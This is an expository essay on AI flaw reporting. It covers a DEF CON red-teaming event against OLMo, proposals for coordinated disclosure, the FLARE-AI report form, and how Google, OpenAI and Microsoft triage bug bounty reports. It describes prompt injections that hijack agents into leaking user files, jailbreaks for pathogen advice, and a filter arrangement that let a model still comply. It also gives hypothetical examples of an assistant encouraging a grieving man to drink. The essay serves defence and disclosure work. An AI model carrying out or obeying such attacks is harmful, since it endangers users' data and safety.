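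The warning also left every other use open until someone showed it to be unsafe. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with a second approach, in which the developer lists the uses it has good evidence are safe and treats all others as outside the model's purpose. Safety engineers work more in the second way, but it would be a large change for companies that sell their models as suitable for almost anything. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution probably combines the two.

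### Where reporters, judges and the developer struggled

The organisers had suggested looking for harm to groups that existing tests overlook, such as the Māori. Most of the hackers who took part tried to get past the safeguards instead, although the form could be used to report either kind of finding.

Many of them also found the standard of proof frustrating. The judges rejected a series of single-prompt jailbreaks from one security engineer. During the first day they added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that broke a promise in the card, and raised the bounty for a systematic flaw to $500. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so the judges soon stopped paying $50 for them, which frustrated the engineer again. After several conversations with the panel, he built broader demonstrations and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in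 all, almost a third of the money paid out.

McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies recognise single examples but limit how many they pay for. Participants also needed a lot of in-person help, and the software didn't let them label the model's answers by hand as, say, toxic or harmless. McGregor and colleagues consider manual labelling the most useful feature a future version could add.

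The judges saw each report as something like a small scientific paper. They began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the reporter had only shown another example of a known problem. Harm was hard to judge even when the evidence was good. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on who asks it, and a picture of a religious figure that is celebrated in one country can be illegal in another.

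On the second day the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean. This was understandable for a two-day event with a small panel. A company that kept the same rule would receive few reports of failures in other languages, which its own tests may also cover least.

The panel could call on legal experts, and it looked up chemical formulas to check whether they were dangerous. If an organisation can't judge reports about some use of its model, McGregor and colleagues advise it to consider prohibiting that use. This makes sense for chemistry but works less well for emotional support, because people will go on confiding in a chatbot even if its documentation prohibits it, and the company would then have a reason to reject their reports.

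OLMo worked with WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests and answers. In the version at DEF CON, when WildGuard detected one, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer, and OLMo could still comply. While handling reports, the panel discovered that this arrangement was more permissive than expected. Some apparent flaws in the model therefore came from the way the developer's engineers had connected it to the filter. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation must cover the whole system, much as Majumdar and colleagues argue that tests should.

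### The 2025 proposals for outside testers

The DEF CON participants had permission to test the model, a form to fill in and judges they could talk to. People who find flaws in commercial models on their own often have none of these. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced proposals by 34 authors that would provide all three.

One was a standard flaw report that would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. Reports about a model's answers should also include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, the lesson DEF CON's judges had tried to teach.

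Another proposal was legal protection, or safe harbour, for testers acting in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. A tester who wants to measure a failure rate may need to send thousands of automated prompts, so these terms can deter testers from gathering the evidence a good report needs. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke the company's published rules for research. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that testers should also be protected from account bans.

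Promises from companies don't change the law. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to people who test AI. The extension matters for harm findings because someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher. HackerOne's business is running reporting programmes, so it would profit from more of them, but the protection would also help testers who don't use its platform.

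The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive flaw reports and pass them to every affected party, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. It would share reports this widely because a flaw in one model is often present in others. For example, Google's and OpenAI's models shared a training-data weakness.

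### The objection that security disclosure already exists

Computer security already has report forms, coordinators and customs about when to publish. A separate system for AI would need its own staff and money, and testers would have to work out which system applied. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing disclosure policies to machine learning. CERT/CC once listed disclosure problems peculiar to internet-connected devices, but now regards many of them as general problems that also affect AI. The Carnegie Mellon argument for using cyber institutions also supports this approach.

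Cattell and colleagues reply that existing disclosure practices would need substantial changes. Companies often update a hosted model without telling its users, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw or confirm that it was fixed. A company can also reject a valid report by claiming that the failures fall within the model's normal error rate, which outsiders may be unable to check. Above all, many harms don't meet the definition of a vulnerability.

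The public records that do accept reports of harm have different requirements. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, has an entry called "external harms" for attacks whose damage reaches beyond the system, for instance to its users or to society, but the entry doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. ATLAS's incident reporting form is broader, but it covers only events that have already happened. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) groups its records under security, ethics and performance, and it also accepts hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm.

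Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared the forms of 12 reporting systems, including these:

| | CERT/CC | ATLAS | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Vulnerabilities | Incidents of all kinds | Vulnerabilities and hazards |
| Required fields | 13 | 15 | 6 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 53 | 13–19 |
| Shares or coordinates reports with other organisations | Yes | Yes | No |
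| Allows public disclosure | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a tester finds that a hiring model ranks wheelchair users lower than equally qualified applicants, and no employer has used it yet. AVID could record the flaw as a hazard. The flaw wouldn't fit ATLAS's incident form until someone had missed out on a job because of it, and it would probably never qualify for a CVE. But AVID doesn't coordinate with other organisations, so the tester would still have to tell the developer and any other company whose model might have the same bias.

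### What had been adopted by 2026

Longpre and colleagues have partly answered the objection with FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form that connects existing reporting systems and isn't meant to replace them. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next, so a tester reporting a jailbreak will see questions about attackers that someone reporting bad advice to a grieving user can skip. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

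Only six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to about 30. The definition of a flaw has also expanded to include conditions that let a system violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A company can't avoid this definition just by publishing a vague model card, though people will disagree about what the company's implicit policies are.

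FLARE-AI connects to several systems, including VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating security disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that CERT/CC specialists will review the reports that arrive this way, arrange disclosure with affected companies where necessary, and can issue CVE identifiers. This addresses the duplication of work for security flaws but does less for harm, because CERT/CC's own form accepts only vulnerabilities. Someone who reports stereotyping still depends on the developer or on a database such as AVID.

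FLARE-AI came out on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the others, it produces a file and a list of suggested recipients, and whoever is reporting the flaw has to send the file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to fixing the flaws reported to them. Longpre and colleagues have tried the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found earlier. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

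The rest of the 2025 programme has made less visible progress. FLARE-AI handles some of the routing that the proposed centre would do, but leaves repairs and publication dates to whoever receives the report. Only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey allow anonymous reports, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer.

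Harm without an attacker is even harder to report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied AI companies' rules for outside reports and found that, of the AI problems they compared, companies were least willing to accept reports of hallucinations, in which a model states false information as fact. Only 14% of the rules that mentioned hallucinations accepted reports of them, so most of those companies would have rejected Shea-Blymyer's prize-winning report.

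## How Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sort outside reports

An outsider who finds a flaw in a commercial AI product usually has to report it to the company that makes the product. In a process security people call triage, the company then decides who will read the report, how serious the flaw is and whether to pay for it. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all run bug bounties for their AI products. All three pay for reports of attacks that use a hidden instruction to steal a user's files, but none lists a reward for finding that a chatbot gives bad advice to a suicidal user. The companies differ mainly in how they handle the reports they don't pay for.

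### Google's single reward panel

Google began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, through a bounty program that already covered more than software flaws. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social app might let people check which of their contacts have joined. If the app doesn't limit the number of checks, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. Google wouldn't want to remove such a useful feature, so the fix is a limit or some other protection against large-scale misuse.

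Under these older rules, a panel rated each report's probability and impact and paid between $100 and $13,337. Impact was broader than in CVSS because it included privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of people at risk.

In its 2023 criteria for AI, Google accepted or rejected reports largely according to whether someone other than the tester could get hurt:

| Subject of the report | Accepted | Rejected |
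|---|---|---|
| Prompts | An injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account | A jailbreak or false answer in the tester's own session |
| Training data | Recovery of sensitive, non-public data | Recovery of public data |
| Altered inputs | A reliable way to fool a security control | A wrong answer with no feasible route to harm |
| Model theft | The exact design or weights of a confidential model | An approximate copy |

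Google also rejected answers to harmful questions if the tester could have found the same answers online.

According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company had by then received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, a similar share to Google's other bounties. Many researchers had sent jailbreaks even though Google did not pay for them, and Google gave three reasons for this policy. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays the first person to report a flaw. Finally, there may be endless ways to jailbreak a model. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real damage, and planned grants for selected researchers to study how to rate them and recognise duplicates.

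In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into their own programme, announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The programme put rewards for abuse and security in one set of tables. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a report qualifies only if interaction with a generative model is integral to the flaw. By that definition, the outdated copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's red team found in an AI video service would count as an ordinary security flaw.

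Google's rewards depend on the damage and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google divides its products into three tiers: flagship (including Search and the Gemini apps), standard and other. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting one that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and $10,000 in the lowest. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for attacks that steal a model or help someone phish. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top payment to $30,000.

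One panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest amount available in either the abuse or the security table. A tester who finds that a hidden instruction makes Gemini delete someone's calendar doesn't have to decide whether that is abuse or a security flaw, and won't be paid less for choosing the wrong category.

SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among the things Google excludes. But Google does pay for data theft and account changes, and prompt injection is a common way to do both. Most likely, Google pays for what an attacker achieves with an injection, but not for the injection alone.

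Google sends complaints about what a model says to the feedback function inside each product, not to its panel. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function records details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The fix is also different and usually involves further safety training across the whole model.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by the time it opened the programme. Most of that probably came from an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The average was above $5,000 a report, compared with roughly $350 in the first year of the public scheme. Invited experts may find more serious flaws, but they also work beside Google's engineers, who can immediately explain what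 would qualify.

### OpenAI's two bounties and its private contests

OpenAI opened its Security Bug Bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI did not accept reports about a model's behaviour through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty. Testers had to submit them through a feedback form and received no reward, although OpenAI promised legal protection to those who followed its policy.

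On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Three groups of problems are in scope:

- *Agents.* An attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, or an agent takes forbidden actions on OpenAI's website on a large scale. Other harmful actions count if the tester can show plausible and material harm.
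- *OpenAI's secrets.* A model reveals proprietary information connected with its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other confidential information.
- *Accounts.* Someone evades a ban, gets around controls on automated use or makes an account look more trustworthy than it is.

Two of these groups mainly protect OpenAI, though the rules on accounts can protect other people too. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 before fixing the biological jailbreak, and a way to evade bans would have weakened its protection against that jailbreak.

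If a user can reach data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report sent to its Security Bug Bounty instead. Its safety and security teams both triage reports and can move misfiled ones to the other programme. Twitter's security bounty, by contrast, was to close misdirected bias reports as "Not Applicable".

The two programmes share most of their rules, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its payments for security flaws in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000 before bonuses. Good reports earn a multiple of the basic sum because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug.

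OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI accepts jailbreaks on some dangerous subjects, but only in private campaigns. In its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), testers had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts would earn $10,000.

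The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had five questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. OpenAI then made the contest permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top prize to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Applicants have to meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

This design removes Google's difficulties with paying for jailbreaks. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so its staff know what a dangerous answer looks like. It pays the full prize for the first universal jailbreak, so it doesn't have to compare hundreds of similar prompts. The private format also keeps dangerous answers from the public. But the agreement for GPT-5.5 covered every prompt, answer and finding. A tester who suspected that the same prompt would work on a competitor's model couldn't warn the competitor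 without OpenAI's permission. By contrast, Google sums up its own bounty policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for time to repair a flaw but doesn't try to control what the finder publishes afterwards.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI's safety programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule helps the people who check the report. Google's staff have said that when they fail to reproduce an AI flaw, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. An attack that rare has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. If an attack works half the time, the chance of five failures in a row is only about 3%.

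OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many trials a tester must run, and a few trials give little evidence of whether an attack meets the threshold. If a hijack succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the Wilson formula used earlier for the image generator gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 76%. The attack's true success rate could easily be one third or two thirds.

Chance can therefore decide who gets paid. A hijack that works 40% of the time will succeed at least 5 times in more than a third of 10-try tests, and one that works 60% of the time will succeed fewer than 5 times in about one test in six. A tester who wanted the whole interval to lie above 50% would need 9 successes in 10.

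More trials narrow the interval, though slowly. With 50 successes in 100 trials, it is about 40% to 60%, which still includes the threshold. But the hijack with a true rate of 40% would reach the threshold only about 3% of the time. OpenAI could make the rule fairer by publishing how many trials it requires and rerunning borderline attacks itself. The trials should also vary the user's request and the surrounding text, because 100 repetitions of one set-up don't show how often the attack would work in another user's inbox.

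The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to steal data in a forum post that 10,000 people's agents read. If it works 10% of the time, about 1,000 people lose their data, but the report falls well below the threshold. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about 50% of the time, so it would have been a borderline case unless it had gone to the Security Bug Bounty because of the two software flaws it involved. A company might sensibly require a high success rate for attacks that make an agent send one badly worded email and accept a much lower one for attacks that make it leak an inbox.

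### Microsoft's severity table and its list of content

Microsoft starts from the damage an attack does to other people's security. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's existing severity scale to attacks on models. Microsoft counted prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injected text substantially changed the model's behaviour and affected someone besides the attacker. Microsoft asked testers to send other cases to the product's feedback channel, like ordinary bugs.

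In the current document, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions for that user without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, Microsoft rates it one level lower, as "important". The same ratings apply to altered inputs, such as a doctored image that fools a classifier. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, but it sets no minimum success rate.

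Microsoft rates attacks that infer secrets from a model by how confidential the information is. It rates copying a confidential model through its own interface as critical, even if the copy is only functionally equivalent, whereas Google's 2023 criteria rejected approximate copies. Microsoft rates finding out whether a person's record was in confidential training data as moderate. For the HIV clinic's model described earlier, it would therefore rate theft of the model as more severe than an attack that reveals who the patients are. This ranking is defensible because a membership attack tests one record at a time and the attacker must already have the record, but it probably understates the harm to a patient whose employer learns the result.

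Microsoft lists content harms separately and gives them no severity ratings. The list has eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, inappropriate language, unfair treatment of demographic groups, malicious uses, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the system. Microsoft says it welcomes reports about harm to society and uses them to revise the list.

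These reports no longer go to product feedback. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, testers can submit them through the same portal as security flaws, choosing "AI derived harm" as the type of impact. The Microsoft Security Response Center can't accept sexual material involving children, so testers must report it by other routes.

Content reports don't earn a bounty. Awards for security flaws in Copilot run from $250 to $30,000. A critical case of what Microsoft calls inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, earns $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the quality of the report. Critical request forgery, the type of flaw in the AI video service, earns $10,000 to $20,000. In October 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its bounty programmes would assess reports as complete or not complete, which may change how quality affects the award.

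Microsoft may publicly credit someone for an unpaid report if it led to a vulnerability fix. It isn't clear whether retraining a model to respond better to grieving users would count as a vulnerability fix. The company has a separate list of credits for AI safety, but Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* describes it as a list of people who privately disclosed *security* vulnerabilities in AI services. A 2025 version listed only David Noever of PeopleTec.

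### Four reports under three sets of rules

Suppose a tester sends each company four reports about its main AI assistant. In the first, an instruction hidden in a shared document makes the assistant send a user's files to the person who wrote the document. In the second, the tester jailbreaks the assistant into writing an obscene poem. In the third, a jailbreak produces practical advice, which the tester couldn't find anywhere else, on making a dangerous pathogen. In the fourth, a man who has just lost his wife asks an assistant that nobody has tampered with how to get through the night, and it encourages him to drink until he can't feel anything.

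The table applies the companies' announcements and published criteria. "Not settled" marks a question they leave open.

| Report | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked files | AI bounty, up to $15,000 before bonuses | Safety Bug Bounty, if the attack works at least half the time. *Not settled:* the fate of a serious attack that works less often | Critical if the user needn't click anything, otherwise important. Up to $12,000 if Microsoft treats it as information disclosure |
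| Obscene poem | Product feedback, no reward | Out of scope, no reward. *Not settled:* where to send it instead | Portal, as "AI derived harm". No severity rating or bounty. *Not settled:* how offensive it must be to be in scope |
| Pathogen advice | Product feedback, no reward. *Not settled:* whether there is a faster route for urgent dangers | Private contest, up to $50,000, for accepted testers with a universal jailbreak. *Not settled:* whether the public programme would take a single dangerous answer | Portal, as "AI derived harm". Probably in scope, but no severity rating or bounty |
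| Advice to the widower | Product feedback, no reward | No listed category, and probably no reward. *Not settled:* whether it could qualify case by case | Portal, as "AI derived harm", under self-harm. No severity rating or bounty |

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft disagree least about the leaked files, because the attack has a victim, an attacker and a result that engineers can check. They differ mainly in how much they pay and in the success rate that OpenAI requires.

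The companies differ most in how they handle the pathogen advice. Google publicly tells testers to report it through the same feedback function as the obscene poem. Its safety teams may well treat the two very differently, but the tester has no way to know. Microsoft's list distinguishes them by whether the information is readily available, but gives neither a severity rating.

OpenAI's position on the third report is unclear. Its announcement excludes jailbreaks from the public programme, but excludes general bypasses of its content rules only when they have no demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI may also reward unlisted flaws that provide a direct path to user harm and that discrete steps would repair. A tester could argue that the pathogen advice provides such a path. It is harder to argue that discrete steps would repair the flaw, because blocking one prompt is a discrete step but leaves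 similar prompts open.

The same condition would be an obstacle for the report about the widower. The harm is direct, but fixing it might take months of training and testing rather than a change an engineer can make and check off. OpenAI also says the programme is meant to protect against misuse and abuse, and the widower did neither. Microsoft does have a category for what happened to him, since its self-harm entry covers encouragement of behaviour that may lead to physical or psychological injury.

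### The case for separate channels

The two kinds of report need different repairs. An engineer can block images from unknown servers in an afternoon, while the people who train the model may have to change its behaviour without making it refuse harmless requests. Google warned testers in its older rules that abuse reports might take longer to assess than others, because staff had to consider how a real attack would work and what would motivate the attacker. If one team handled everything in order of arrival, an urgent report of a leak could be held up by a dispute over whether a poem was offensive.

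The number of reports is a growing problem too. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in that bounty after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the number of duplicate reports is 15 times the 2023 level, and the average report is three times as long. Submissions to Microsoft also rose markedly in the second half of its latest bounty year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

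Those figures are for security reports, whose senders at least claim to have found a technical flaw. Paying for offensive text would probably attract many more reports, since anyone can produce it and a program can produce thousands of examples overnight. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 had this problem on a small scale with their $50 bounty.

Google's argument about metadata is less convincing. A report does need the model's version and the conversation's context, but a company can collect them and still require a formal report. Microsoft asks testers to type a short command that displays the conversation's identifier and to include the identifier in their submission. For a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot during a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft had testers press the "thumbs down" button and enter the identifier with the words "MSRC report", which gave the product team its data. The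 testers then explained what had gone wrong to the security team in a full report filed through the portal.

### Lost reports and unpaid harm

A feedback button suits a complaint about one answer, but many harm findings concern a pattern across answers, like the image generator that drew secretaries as women. A tester who had labelled 200 images could report each one with the button, but no single image would show anything wrong, and the feedback team might never connect the reports. The tester needs to submit the prompts, counts and method together in a document, which a bounty form is designed to receive.

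Reports can also get lost between channels. For example, a tester might discover that an assistant gives a distressed user worse advice after reading a hidden instruction in an email. This prompt injection harms the user but doesn't steal data or change an account. Google's reward panel might treat it as only bad content, while the safety staff might treat it as an attack that belongs with security. OpenAI's triage by both teams protects best against this, at least for reports that fit one of its two programmes. Microsoft's single portal also helps, because the tester only has to choose a category, which staff can correct.

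Because the companies pay for security flaws, testers have more reason to study attacks than harm to ordinary users. Someone with a free week and the right skills could look for a data leak worth $15,000 at Google, or could interview bereaved people and test how Gemini responds to them, unpaid. Most professional testers will choose the leak. Ordinary users do report some harm without payment, as they did with Twitter's cropping model, but they could see the bad crops and compare them in public. A man who talks to a chatbot while drinking alone at night is unlikely to run a controlled test or file a report.

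A valuable finding may earn no reward if the company doesn't need to change any code. In the Microsoft 365 event, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities it could address by updating a product's documentation. Under that rule, the winning DEF CON report would have earned nothing, because it led only to a new warning in OLMo's model card.

Rewards also affect what other people learn. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more in its Google & Alphabet bounty, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. It expects these reports to give researchers new ideas. Complaints about content earn nothing, so they can't qualify, and a researcher studying how chatbots respond to grief would have to start without knowing what earlier testers had found.

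Paying for every harmful answer would be a mistake, but OpenAI's biological contest shows that a company can pay for some of them if it sets the task and chooses the judges in advance. A company could run a similar contest on how models respond to distressed users, with guidelines like those of Microsoft's red team. The prize would have to go to whoever found a failure that recurs in ordinary conversations, because if it went to the single worst answer, most entries would be jailbreaks.
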